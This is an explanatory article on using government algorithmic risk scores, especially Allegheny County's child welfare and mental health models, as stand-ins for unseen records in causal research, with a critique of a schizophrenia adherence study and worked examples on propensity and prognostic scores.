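# Algorithmic Risk Scores as Proxies for Unseen Data in Criminal Justice and Social Services Research

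## How agencies build risk scores and why researchers may see only the score

A risk score is a number, computed from a person's records, that estimates the chance of a specific event within a set period, such as a new arrest within three years of leaving prison or a child's removal from home within two years of a hotline call. Public agencies in the United States compute these scores from administrative records, the data they collect while running their services, such as jail bookings, benefit claims and child welfare referrals. Courts in several states use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores its prisoners with a tool called PATTERN. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a well-documented example in child welfare. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have consulted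 it since August 2016.

Agencies built these tools to help officials make decisions. Some researchers now use the scores as proxies when they cannot obtain the records. A proxy is a variable that takes the place of one the analyst cannot observe. How well a score works as a proxy depends heavily on how the agency built it.

### From linked records to a number

Unlike most counties, Allegheny County already had a data system that linked each person's contacts with child protection, the jail, mental health services and other programmes. Hotline staff could look up these records but had no consistent way to weigh them, so a father's recent criminal record might influence one decision and go unread in the next. In 2014 the county invited proposals and hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team describes the first version of its risk model in enough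 detail to follow step by step in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

The developers first had to choose a label, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. They cared about harm to the child, but no file records it reliably. Deaths and near-deaths were far too rare to model, because only 21 children had such an incident more than 50 days after a referral over about five years. A finding that abuse had been "substantiated" did not mean much for most referrals. The team settled on two events that the county does record: placement in foster care within two years, among children whose referral the county had investigated, and a new referral within two years, among children whose referral it had screened out. The developers acknowledged that both events partly reflect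 the agency's own decisions. Later versions kept only removal from home because a high re-referral score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 review of research.

The county's data ran from September 2008 to April 2016. The team built the model on referrals from April 2010 to April 2014, which left time for a history before each referral and a follow-up after it. Each child in each referral became one row. A referral on July 1, 2013 that named two children produced two rows, each with the family's history up to that day and the child's outcomes up to July 1, 2015. Siblings each have a row, and a child reported repeatedly has several, so the total of 76,964 is not a count of referrals, though descriptions of the tool often give it as "nearly 77,000 referrals".

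The team added information to each row about every parent, sibling, alleged perpetrator and other adult named in the referral. The information covered jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, behavioural health services (with categories of diagnosis) and the poverty rate of the ZIP code. The first version left out birth records, homeless services and school data. The developers recorded whether each person had any contact with a service, and how much, over windows of 90, 180, 365 and 548 days. This gave them more than 800 covariates, which are measured characteristics of a person that an analysis takes into account.

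They then fitted a probit regression, which adds up weighted covariates and converts the sum into a probability. In the placement model,

p = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₁x₇₁),

where the x's are the covariates, the b's are weights estimated from past cases, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only 71 covariates remained because the team had discarded the rest in two rounds. In the first it dropped every covariate whose t-ratio (the estimated weight divided by its standard error) fell below 1.6. In the second it refitted the model on 50 random draws, each of 30% of the sample, and kept covariates with t-ratios above 2.2. The developers themselves describe both cut-offs as rather arbitrary. The re-referral model kept 59 covariates, some of them the same, so that 112 of the original 800 or more counted towards either score.

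To test the result, the team estimated the weights on a random 70% of the rows and scored the other 30%. The placement model without race, which the county adopted, had an AUC of 0.76, and the re-referral model had an AUC of 0.72. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event was scored higher than one who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding race raised both AUCs by about 0.02 at most.

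Probabilities such as 0.09 are awkward to use on a busy hotline, so the county converted each one into a rank from 1 to 20. A child with a placement score of 20 is in the riskiest 5%. For each referral, the screener saw only the highest score that any child received on either model.

COMPAS combines criminal history with answers to a questionnaire, while PATTERN relies on criminal and prison records. Developers build both in much the same way. They label past cases, use them to set weights, and use the weights to calculate a score that officials can read at a glance.

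### Confounding and the two uses of a score

People who walk with a stick fall more often than people who do not. This is because frail people are more likely both to carry a stick and to fall, not because sticks cause falls. Frailty here is a confounder, a characteristic that affects both who receives the treatment and what happens to them. In this field, "treatment" means any condition whose effect a study examines, such as detention, a training programme or a missed prescription.

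A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 frail people use a walking stick, and that 40% of the users and 50% of the non-users fall in a year. Among 100 robust people, 20 use a stick, and 5% of the users and 10% of the non-users fall. Across both groups, 33% of stick users fall but only 18% of non-users, so sticks appear to increase the risk of falling. Within each group, however, sticks lower the risk, by 10 percentage points among the frail and 5 among the robust. The average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome if everyone rather than no one used a stick, is a reduction of 7.5 points. A researcher without a measure of frailty gets the direction of the effect wrong.

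County data contain many confounders like this. People who miss their medication, enter a programme or sit in jail before trial differ in many ways from those who do not, and the agency often has records of these differences.

Unlike a researcher, a hotline screener needs a score to help with only one decision and has other information at hand. The AFST score does not reflect the current allegation, which the screener hears from the caller and weighs alongside the score. Under the policy that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, the default is to investigate a household that scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16, and not to investigate one that scores 12 or less if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Screeners in one set of interviews did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, but they could still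 disregard a score when the caller's account suggested a different level of risk.

A researcher who enters the score as a covariate has no such second source. Like frailty in the example, the score is meant to let the researcher compare people who were alike before the treatment. Noroozizadeh, Welle and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Medication Non-adherence on Adverse Outcomes*, used Allegheny County's scores this way for patients with schizophrenia because the county could not share the fuller records. A score that ranks people well by risk may not be enough for this purpose. If it leaves out a confounder, the researcher's estimate will be biased.

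### What the law lets an agency release

An agency that links its records has to follow the rules for every kind of record. In Pennsylvania, these rules come from several federal and state statutes.

The federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health records, and Pennsylvania has its own rule for records of mental health treatment. The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Confidentiality of Records Changes Due to ACT 32 of 2022* (2023) gives the current text. Documents about people in treatment are confidential, and without the person's written consent they may go only to the following: those providing the treatment, the county administrator, a court in proceedings under the mental health act, recipients allowed by federal rules when a federal agency provides the treatment, and, since 2022, organisations complying with HIPAA's privacy rule.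 Pennsylvania's requirements were stricter before that change, according to PerformCare, a behavioural health managed care company.

A federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, gives even more protection to records of drug and alcohol treatment. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) relaxed parts of it in a 2024 rule, with compliance required by February 16, 2026. Patients can now give a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, and public health authorities can receive de-identified records without consent. The regulation is still stricter than HIPAA in barring use of the records against a patient in legal proceedings unless the patient consents or a court orders it. The stated reason is that fear of prosecution keeps people out of treatment, and a file linking treatment episodes to jail bookings is close to what those patients would fear.

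Child welfare has the most explicit restrictions. Section 6339 of Pennsylvania's domestic relations title makes reports of suspected abuse confidential, along with other information that the state or a county obtains about them (summarised in the Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Disclosure of Confidential Child Abuse and Neglect Records*, 2022). The next section, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Release of information in confidential reports*, lists who may see this information. The list includes physicians, courts, police, school administrators and prospective adoptive parents, each under conditions, but not outside researchers.

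Separate rules cover research access. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Studies of data in records* (2022) lets the state department conduct or authorise studies of the data, provided that no study contains a name or other information that could identify the subject of a report. The Pennsylvania Code's *Confidentiality of family case records* similarly lets a county agency authorise research on the family case files it keeps if the material includes nothing that "may directly or indirectly identify persons involved in the case". Outside researchers also need the administrator's written approval. Where the child protection statute covers part of a file, the statute takes precedence.

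Criminal history is less secret than the rest. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania notes in *Mezzacappa v. Northampton County* that the state's Criminal History Record Information Act dates from 1980 and binds both state and county agencies. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Security requirements for repositories* requires agencies to keep the records confidential and secure, but its *General regulations* (2023) directs the State Police to give criminal history to any individual who requests it. Medical and psychiatric information falls outside the act, so other laws govern it. A researcher could therefore look up a named person's criminal history fairly easily but still be unable to link it to a treatment or child welfare record, because linking them requires a name and the agency has to remove names.

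The word "indirectly" in the county rule matters because removing names may not be enough to prevent identification. Twenty yes-or-no fields allow 1,048,576 combinations, and Allegheny County has about 1.25 million residents. Real fields distinguish people less well than this because many are related and some combinations are much more common than others. But the AFST had more than 800 fields, including the ages of everyone in the household and the timing of jail stays, and a neighbour or reporter who knew a few of those facts might identify the family. With a score from 1 to 20, each child shares a score with thousands of others, and nobody outside the agency has a list of scores to match it against.

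None of these Pennsylvania provisions applies specifically to risk scores. A score built from confidential files is also sensitive when it is attached to a name. An agency that releases scores but withholds records is judging how easily somebody could identify the people in them, and it can judge differently for different recipients. Allegheny County, for example, gave the AFST's developers a de-identified copy of the linked records. When a county tells an outside team that it cannot share the data, the obstacle may be a statute or the terms of one agreement.

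### What hundreds of fields lose as one number

Suppose the weighted sums for two children both give a score of 14. One is a toddler with no earlier referrals whose parents have both had treatment for addiction. The other is a teenager with three earlier referrals and a spell on juvenile probation. A researcher wants to evaluate a home-visiting programme that enrols only families with a parent in addiction treatment. Only the toddler's family can enrol, but the researcher cannot tell the two children apart if the data set holds only their scores.

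The weights add to the problem because the developers chose them to predict foster care and new referrals. The developers drop a field in the first round if it does little to predict those two events, even if it strongly affects who receives some treatment. They can also drop a field that predicts placement well but overlaps with another. They warn that a field missing from the final list is not necessarily a weak predictor, and that even researchers cannot interpret the list and its weights.

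Ranking also discards information. When the developers sorted the children in their test sample by predicted risk, 2% of the lowest quarter were later placed in foster care, compared with 6% of the next 44%, 16% of the next quarter and 36% of the top 7%. Risk rises slowly through most of the range and steeply at the top, so the difference in risk between scores of 19 and 20 is probably much larger than between 3 and 4. An analysis that enters the rank as an ordinary number treats the two differences as equal. The score shown to the screener is less informative still, because a 20 could come from any child in the household and from either model.

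A researcher who has only the score cannot inspect its hidden inputs, the records and processing steps behind it. Allegheny County has published its list of covariates and supplies the weights on request. Even with both, an analyst cannot recover the records from a placement score, because each score depends on 71 unknowns.

The same records can yield summaries other than the score. In January 2017 the developers tried a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on about 730 of the covariates. Its AUC for placement was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the regression. Of the children who later entered foster care, 24% were in the riskiest quarter under the forest only, and 5% under the regression only. Some of the forest's lead may be an artefact, because a random split of rows can put one sibling in the training data and another in the test data, and a flexible method can exploit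 their resemblance. But the two methods used largely the same files, and 29% of the children who were eventually placed were in the riskiest quarter under only one of them.

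## The Allegheny County schizophrenia study and its argument for using scores

Noroozizadeh and colleagues set out to measure how much sooner people with schizophrenia come to harm when they go without antipsychotic medication. Worsening illness confounds a simple comparison of patients who refill their prescriptions with those who don't, because it may lead a patient both to stop taking medication and to end up in hospital. Allegheny County's files hold many signs of such a decline, but the county instead gave the researchers five risk scores per patient, updated monthly. Each score is a probability rather than a rank like the AFST's, so the researchers lost less detail than a user of that tool would. Pim Welle, one of the paper's four authors, works for the county's human services department.

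### Patients, treatment and outcome

The cohort is 6,827 adults with a schizophrenia diagnosis, each followed month by month for up to 96 months from the first antipsychotic prescription they filled on record.

The treatment here is non-adherence, so the "treated" patients are the ones without medication. The authors used refill records to count the days in each month for which a patient had a supply, and they classed the patient as non-adherent in any month with 10 or fewer such days. (A patient can have a supply and not take it.) Cut-offs between 6 and 24 days gave much the same results. The appendix twice gives a different definition, more than 10 days *without* a supply. A patient with 15 covered days in a 30-day month would be adherent under the first definition and non-adherent under the second. The discrepancy probably matters little, because the second definition is equivalent to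 a cut-off of about 20 covered days, which is within the range the authors tried.

The outcome is death, involuntary hospitalization or a jail booking, whichever comes first. Welle, Montana and colleagues (2023) describe how involuntary hospitalization works in *Analysis of Allegheny County's Involuntary Hospitalization (302) Program*. A relative, police officer or doctor petitions for an examination. If the examining physician finds that the person is a clear and present danger to themselves or others, a psychiatric hospital can hold the person for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay. The county has about 3,700 such hospitalizations a year. The decision depends partly on who examines the patient. Psychiatrists uphold 70% of petitions on average and other physicians uphold 86%, so the same crisis can count toward the outcome for one patient and not for another.

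The first recorded event was involuntary hospitalization for 24% of the schizophrenia patients, a jail booking for 13% and death for 8%. The other 54% had none of these events on record when their follow-up ended. Combining the three events counts a night in jail the same as a death. The researchers accepted this because existing methods for estimating effects on event times cannot easily handle several kinds of event, some of which recur or fall in the same month.

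The study compared patients by their adherence in a single month, rather than comparing those who always took their medication with those who never did. It took snapshots at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after the first prescription. Each snapshot included patients who had not yet had an event and had at least one more month of data. The study split these patients by adherence in the snapshot month and measured the time from then to the first event. The covariates were age, race, gender, education, adherence in every earlier month, and the five scores at the time of the snapshot. The 3-month estimate therefore compares patients who had medication in month 3 with patients who did not but were otherwise alike on these covariates, including adherence in months 1 and 2.

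The authors also dropped patients whose demographic characteristics fully determined whether they were adherent, since these patients had no counterpart for comparison. This left 5,951 patients at 3 months and 4,893 at 12 months. The authors did not use the risk scores in this step, so some of the remaining patients may still have had no counterpart with similar scores.

### Restricted mean event time

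The average time to an event can't be calculated when half the patients have not had one, so the study uses the restricted mean event time, which is the average number of event-free months up to a fixed limit. For example, suppose the limit is 12 months and there are three patients. One has an event at month 4, one has an event at month 10, and one has none. The third counts as 12, so the restricted mean is (4 + 10 + 12) / 3, or about 8.7 months.

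Some patients drop out of view before the limit. For this reason the authors first estimate a survival curve S(u), the probability that a patient is still event-free u months after the snapshot, and then take the area under it:

restricted mean event time = ∫₀ᴹ S(u) du, with M = 96 months.

When follow-up is complete, the area equals the simple average. In the example, everyone is event-free for the first 4 months, two thirds of the patients for the next 6 and one third for the last 2, so the area is 4 + 4 + 0.67 = 8.67 months.

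For each patient i with covariates Zᵢ, the authors estimate one restricted mean for non-adherence, μ₁(Zᵢ), and one for adherence, μ₀(Zᵢ). The average treatment effect is the mean difference:

ATE = (1/N) Σ [μ₁(Zᵢ) − μ₀(Zᵢ)].

A negative number means events come sooner without medication. An effect of −3 is an average loss of three event-free months out of a possible 96. This average could come from a few patients who lose years or from many who lose weeks.

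Each patient was either adherent or non-adherent at the snapshot, so a model has to fill in the other restricted mean. The authors did this in several ways:

- A T-learner fits one survival model to the adherent patients and another to the non-adherent, and runs every patient through both.
- An S-learner fits a single model with adherence as one more covariate, then switches that covariate on and off.
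- Matching takes the predicted event time of a patient and compares it with the average prediction for the 1, 5 or 20 most similar patients in the opposite group.
- A causal survival forest, built from many decision trees, estimates the difference directly.

The T-learner, S-learner and matching all need an underlying survival model, and the authors tried four: Cox regression, a standard method that assumes each covariate multiplies the risk by a constant factor; a random survival forest, also made of decision trees; and two neural networks, DeepSurv and DeepHit. Five procedures for each model, plus the causal survival forest, give 21 estimates per snapshot. The random survival forest was best at predicting who would have an event sooner, with a score of about 0.66 on a concordance index, which works much like the AUC. DeepHit scored 0.57 at 3 months and got worse at later snapshots.

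### The five county scores

The scores estimate the probability that a patient will die, enter jail, enter a homeless shelter, be involuntarily hospitalized or overdose on drugs, each within 12 months. The county fitted them by logistic regression, which is closely related to the probit regression behind the AFST. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not see the records that went into the regressions. They mention earlier contact with the criminal justice system, past hospitalizations and other illnesses, but don't list the covariates or weights.

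A later county document, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), gives a better idea of what such records contain. It describes four models that help to find homeless people with severe psychiatric symptoms. The models predict involuntary hospitalization, jail booking, shelter use and fatal overdose within 12 months. They are not the study's scores, since the county built them from boosted decision trees and none of them predicts death from all causes. The hospitalization model has 104 covariates, 56 of them about mental health diagnoses and services. The jail model has 326, 148 of them about criminal charges, bail and earlier jail stays.

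The same document lists gaps in the data. The county has records of health services only if the county, Medicaid or the insurer UPMC paid for them. It has little data on people who recently moved in, and the models leave out data more than five years old. If the study's scores had similar gaps, some patients with other insurance would have looked healthier than they were.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues checked the scores against their own patients' outcomes over 12 months. The AUC was 0.75 for involuntary hospitalization, 0.88 for jail and 0.74 for death. They had no data on shelter entry or overdose, so they did not check those scores.

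The main text describes the performance of all three scores as "strong" and refers to an appendix for the evidence. The appendix describes only the jail score as strong and the hospitalization and death scores as "moderate". The appendix is more accurate, and the difference matters because hospitalizations and deaths make up 71% of the first events in the study.

The county's newer hospitalization model has an AUC of 0.88, but this doesn't show that it is much better than the study's score, because the figure covers 531,269 people who had used county services in the previous five years. Most of them are at very little risk of involuntary hospitalization, and a model can easily rank them below somebody with a history of psychiatric crises. The study's patients, who all have schizophrenia, are harder to tell apart. The authors were right to check the scores on their own cohort rather than rely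 on a county-wide figure.

### Estimates with the scores included

Before adjustment, non-adherent patients had 7.91 fewer event-free months than adherent ones. The authors do not say which month's adherence defines the two groups, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the adjusted ones. At the 3-month snapshot, all estimates except DeepHit's were between −1.2 and −4.4 months. Adjusting for the scores, demographics and earlier adherence together therefore removed between 44% and 85% of the raw gap. DeepHit gave four estimates slightly above zero at 3 months and one of +11.6 at 6 months, which the authors attribute to its poor predictions.

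The table shows how a selection of the estimates changed across snapshots, in months.

| | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,951 | 5,550 | 5,211 | 4,893 |
| Causal survival forest | −3.05 | −2.83 | −1.61 | +0.35 |
| Random survival forest, T-learner | −2.32 | −2.15 | −1.47 | +0.10 |
| Random survival forest, S-learner | −1.18 | −0.93 | −0.55 | +0.05 |
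| Random survival forest, 5 matches | −1.54 | −1.57 | −1.24 | −0.54 |
| Cox regression, T-learner | −3.52 | −2.91 | −2.29 | not reported |

The paper's margins for its estimates are too narrow. They are standard deviations across five repeats, each of which trained the models on a different random part of the same cohort. They therefore reflect how stable the fitting is, but capture little of how much the estimates might change with different patients. For Cox regression with five matches at 3 months, the margin is 0.003 months, or about two hours, which is more precise than a study of 5,951 patients can be.

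The authors find the agreement between methods somewhat reassuring. It helps to rule out the possibility that one badly chosen model produced the result, but it does not address confounding. All 21 estimates rely on the same covariates, so all of them omit any confounder that the five scores do not capture. The similar results for different drugs have the same weakness. The estimated effect hardly varied between injectable and other medication or among the four most common antipsychotics, as one would expect if non-adherence causes the harm, but also if the same unmeasured decline produced all the estimates.

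Three of the four authors have since tested methods of this kind on data where the true effect is known. Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *SurvHTE-Bench*, ran 53 variants on 40 simulated data sets, some of which had a hidden confounder. No method was best on every data set. The causal survival forest and the T-learners, S-learners and matching methods built on survival models stayed fairly stable when there was a hidden confounder. This is mildly reassuring about the choice of methods, but the simulated confounder was either present or absent, and the researchers propose varying its strength in future. A stronger one could produce a larger bias. They also did not test what happens when a risk score replaces the hidden covariates.

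### Why the effect fades by 12 months

The 12-month estimates, taken at face value, would mean that going without medication in month 12 makes little difference. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reject that reading. One of their two explanations is that the survival models predict less well at later snapshots. This is true of DeepHit, but the random survival forest's concordance was 0.659 at 3 months and 0.658 at 12, and its estimates still moved to around zero.

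Their other explanation is selection. The 12-month analysis includes only patients who have gone a year without an event, and these patients tend to be more robust than those it excludes. Suppose, for example, that the adherent and non-adherent groups each start with 100 fragile and 100 robust patients. During the year, 60 of the fragile non-adherent patients and 30 of the fragile adherent patients have an event, while none of the robust patients do. At 12 months, 40 of the remaining 140 non-adherent patients are fragile (29%), compared with 70 of the remaining 170 adherent patients (41%). The adherent group therefore begins the 12-month analysis at higher risk, so the comparison understates the harm of going without medication.

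The study's design may also contribute to the fading. The analysis controls for two earlier months of adherence at 3 months and eleven at 12 months. Among patients with the same eleven-month history, a single month's supply is probably less predictive of their later behavior. The effect of that month could then shrink even if long-term non-adherence remains just as harmful.

### What the authors claim

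Noroozizadeh and colleagues write in the published abstract that "we only make associative claims". Elsewhere they list the assumptions that a causal reading would need, including that they measured every confounder, and accept that some may not hold for their patients. They also acknowledge that confounding may remain and that unmeasured factors could explain the link between non-adherence and earlier events.

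They go further in their recommendations, suggesting that clinicians use the results to explain the risks of non-adherence to patients, and that policymakers use the size of the effect to decide how much to invest in adherence programmes. Both uses make sense only if the causal claim that taking the medication would delay the event is true.

No revised version of the paper or published reply to it seems to have appeared. A randomised trial in the same county should provide more direct evidence on adherence. According to its trial record, Stanford University's *Incentives and Long-Acting Injectable Adherence After Involuntary Hospitalization*, the trial is planned to enrol 1,000 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder and pay a random half of them for keeping up long-acting injections. County risk models help decide who is eligible, but the comparison does not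 depend on them, because random assignment balances the groups on average. The trial will estimate the effect of offering payments, not the effect of a month without medication.

### The argument as numbered premises

The authors never set out their case for the scores as a formal argument, but it amounts to the following:

1. The county computed the scores from the covariates that the researchers are missing.
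2. The scores predict the adverse events.
3. The scores therefore capture those covariates.
4. Adjusting for the scores therefore removes the confounding that those covariates would cause.

Premise 1 rests on the paper's description of how the county fitted its regressions, which there is no particular reason to doubt. However, the premise covers less than it may seem to. The paper lists side effects, stigma, cognitive impairment and a lack of social support among the reasons people stop taking medication, and county files are unlikely to contain good measures of most of these. Even a perfect substitute for the files would leave the confounding from those unmeasured factors in place.

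The evidence for premise 2 is the set of three AUCs, one strong and two moderate, with nothing on the other two scores.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The authors write that the predictive performance "suggests that these scores effectively capture the underlying unmeasured covariates". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because many different histories can produce the same five scores. A more charitable reading is that the scores capture all the information in the records that is relevant to the patient's risk. An AUC of 0.75 is consistent with that reading, but also with scores that miss a good deal of this information.

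The paper states step 4 more strongly in its abstract than in its main text. When the analysis is repeated without the scores, the estimated effects grow. The main text concludes that the scores "partially capture" confounding, while the abstract says the same results "confirm" that the scores adjust for key confounders. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of the remaining 1 to 4 months is due to non-adherence.

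The selection explanation for the 12-month results also counts against the strong version. If the scores captured everything in a patient's condition that affects the outcome, comparing patients with equal scores would correct the imbalance between fragile and robust patients. But the authors appeal to "more favorable unmeasured health characteristics" among those who remain. They could instead argue only that a more robust group is harmed less by missing medication. That would explain an effect close to zero but not one above it, though the better models' estimates above zero are small enough to be noise.

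## When one score can replace many covariates

Five scores may be enough to remove confounding, even though they cannot preserve everything in a county's files. A researcher needs only enough information to make treated and untreated people comparable, and sometimes a single number provides it. Statisticians have proved this for two kinds of number: the propensity score, which summarises how the covariates relate to the chance of treatment, and the prognostic score, which summarises how they relate to the outcome.

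Whether an agency's risk score is either of these is easiest to see in an ideal case, where the agency's records contain every confounder and the score is exactly right. A score is exactly right if, among people with the same records, the share who go on to have the event equals the score. Real scores contain errors and omit confounders, and usually do worse.

Let x stand for all of a person's covariates. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and only one of them happens. If the records contain every confounder, then treated and untreated people with the same x have the same mix of possible outcomes.

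### The propensity score

The propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment, given the covariates:

e(x) = P(treatment | x).

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that if adjusting for all the covariates x would remove the confounding, adjusting for the propensity score e(x) alone removes it too. The result requires that everyone have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

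The first step of the proof shows that families with equal propensity scores have the same mix of covariates, on average, whether or not they enrol in a programme. Suppose that 100 families with a parent in addiction treatment and 300 other families all have a 30% chance of enrolling in a home-visiting programme. On average, 30 of the first group and 90 of the second enrol, while 70 and 210 do not. Families with a parent in addiction treatment make up a quarter of both those who enrol and those who do not, so addiction cannot explain a difference in outcomes between them. The same is true of every other covariate.

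The second step extends this to the outcomes. Suppose a researcher knew how a family would fare both with the programme and without it. Those two outcomes would give some clues about the family's covariates, but none about whether it enrolled, because every family in the group had a 30% chance of enrolling whatever its covariates were. Enrolment within the group therefore works like a lottery, and comparing the families that enrolled with those that did not gives the effect of the programme.

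A researcher can also adjust for something more detailed than the propensity score. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that a set of summaries balances the covariates if and only if it determines the propensity score. The five Allegheny County scores would balance the covariates if patients with the same five scores always had the same chance of going without medication. There is little reason to expect this, because the county weighted its records to predict deaths, jail bookings and similar events, not missed refills. If the scores do remove confounding, they probably do so because they predict outcomes well.

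### The prognostic score

A prognostic score captures everything that the covariates reveal about the outcome a person would have without the treatment. Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, set out the theory. When the outcome is a yes-or-no event, the untreated risk

m₀(x) = P(event without treatment | x)

is a prognostic score, because its probability is all there is to predict about such an event.

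The proof works differently from the one for the propensity score. In a group of former prisoners who would all have a 20% risk of rearrest without a training programme, some may be young with short criminal records and others older with long ones. If younger people are more likely to enrol, participants and non-participants will differ in age and record. Their untreated risk will still be the same, because any subgroup selected using the covariates would have a 20% rearrest rate without the programme. If the covariates include every confounder, enrolment depends only on them and on factors unrelated to rearrest. The participants would therefore have had a 20% rearrest rate without the programme, and the non-participants' actual rate is a fair estimate of that rate.

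Adjusting for a score depends only on which people share a value, not on the value itself. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) makes this point about adjustment in general. Any relabelling that keeps different values apart works equally well, so a prognostic score that was double the correct value for everyone would still group people correctly.

Medical researchers have long used a similar score, the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's illnesses. Many studies adjust for the total instead of the separate diagnoses. *Why summary comorbidity measures such as the Charlson Comorbidity Index* (2015) proves mathematically that this is generally adequate in survival analyses, and its simulations largely support the proof, with the caveat that a summary may be only as good as the variables behind it. This gives some support to using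 county scores, but a county score, like an illness index, has to be a good summary for the particular outcome under study.

### Which effects a prognostic score identifies

A prognostic score always allows a researcher to estimate the effect on the treated, which is the average effect among people who received the treatment. Nguyen and Debray (2019), in *The use of prognostic scores for causal inference*, restate Hansen's proof of this. The treated people's outcomes with treatment are on record, and researchers can use untreated people with the same score to estimate what those outcomes would have been without it.

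Estimating the average treatment effect also requires knowing what would have happened to the untreated people if they had been treated, and the prognostic score may not provide that information. In a constructed example, two equally large groups both have an untreated risk of 0.20. Treatment raises the risk by 0.30 in the first group, where 80% receive it, and by 0.10 in the second, where 20% do. The average treatment effect is 0.20. Because 80% of the treated people are in the first group, the event rate among the treated is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46, compared with 0.20 among the untreated. The difference of 0.26 is the correct effect on the treated, but it overstates the average treatment effect by 30%.

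The prognostic score is enough to estimate the average treatment effect if the effect is the same for everyone. According to *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, it is also enough if the effect varies in a way that is unrelated to who receives the treatment. In the example, the comparison would have given 0.20 if half of each group had received the treatment. If the variation is related to who receives the treatment, the researcher needs more information. Nguyen and Debray add the characteristics that change the size of the effect. Antonelli, Cefalu and colleagues (2016), in *Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment*, add a second prognostic score for the outcome with treatment.

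This condition matters for the schizophrenia study because it reports average treatment effects. Some patients may stop taking their medication because it does little for them, in which case even a perfect prognostic score would underestimate the average treatment effect, since the patients without medication would be those it helps least. The effect on the treated is arguably more useful to a county deciding whether to pay for an adherence programme, because such a programme is for people who are currently missing their medication.

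### Why an agency score is usually neither

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe a risk score as a prediction of what will happen if nobody intervenes. That would make it a prognostic score. But agencies generally fit their models to what did happen, and by then some of the people had received the treatment. If t(x) is the effect of treatment on people with covariates x, their risk is m₀(x) without treatment and m₀(x) + t(x) with it. A share e(x) of them receive it, so an exactly correct score is

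r(x) = (1 − e(x)) m₀(x) + e(x) (m₀(x) + t(x)) = m₀(x) + e(x) t(x).

If the treatment has no effect, t is zero, r equals m₀, and the score can replace the covariates. If it has an effect, people with the same score can have different untreated risks.

In a constructed example with two groups of 1,000 people, treatment raises the risk of anyone who receives it by 0.20. Group A has an untreated risk of 0.20 and a 0.5 chance of treatment, so its score is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. Group B has an untreated risk of 0.28 and a 0.1 chance of treatment, so its score is also 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.30.

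| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated people | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Events among them | 200 | 48 | 248 |
| Untreated people | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Events among them | 100 | 252 | 352 |

The score is perfectly accurate, since 300 of the 1,000 people in each group have the event. A researcher who sees only the score treats all 2,000 people as alike and compares the event rate among the treated, 248/600 = 0.413, with the rate among the untreated, 352/1,400 = 0.251. The difference is 0.162, about a fifth less than the true effect of 0.20. This understates the harm because most of the treated people come from group A, which would have been at lower risk without the treatment.

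The size of the error follows from the formula for r(x). At a given score r, untreated people have a risk of r − e·t and treated people a risk of r + (1 − e)·t. Averaging these over the people who share the score gives

estimated difference = mean of [e(1 − e) t] / [ē(1 − ē)],

where ē is their average chance of treatment. In the example this is (0.17 × 0.20) / 0.21 = 0.162. Because e(1 − e) is never negative, a treatment that harms some people and helps nobody cannot appear helpful. If the effect is the same for everyone, the estimate is never too large, and it falls short by more when people with equal scores differ more in their chances of treatment. With chances of 0.35 and 0.25 in place of 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate would be 0.198. When the effect varies between people, the estimate can also be too large.

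This flaw is therefore unlikely to have created the link between missed medication and earlier harm in Allegheny County. If going without medication were harmless, the scores would contain no effect of it to bias the estimates. If it harms everyone to about the same degree, the flaw would make the estimates too small. They are probably only modestly too small, because the study also adjusted for each patient's earlier adherence, and patients with the same refill history are likely to have fairly similar chances of missing their next refill.

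The shortfall can be much larger when a treatment works well and the agency gives it to the people at highest risk. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) show this in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another referral within six months. They estimated r with a model built from all the calls and m₀ with a model built from only the calls the county had not investigated.

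The model built from all the calls rated a larger share of the uninvestigated cases as high-risk than of the cases in which the county later removed a child from home. One would expect the opposite if social workers can judge risk. If the county had investigated only the half of calls that this model scored highest, it would have missed nearly 50% of the cases that ended in removal, compared with 27% for the model built from uninvestigated calls. Coston and colleagues conclude that the model built from all the calls underestimates the risk of families whom the county's services had helped. Their estimates of what would have happened without an investigation assume that the records contain every confounder, but the comparison with removals does not depend on that assumption.

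A score can be a prognostic score for one treatment but not for another. The AFST's original re-referral model, for example, covered only screened-out children. Its score would estimate untreated risk, as the theory requires, in a study of how investigations affect re-referral, but in a study of a home-visiting programme it could mix treated and untreated risk, because some of the screened-out families may have been in the programme.

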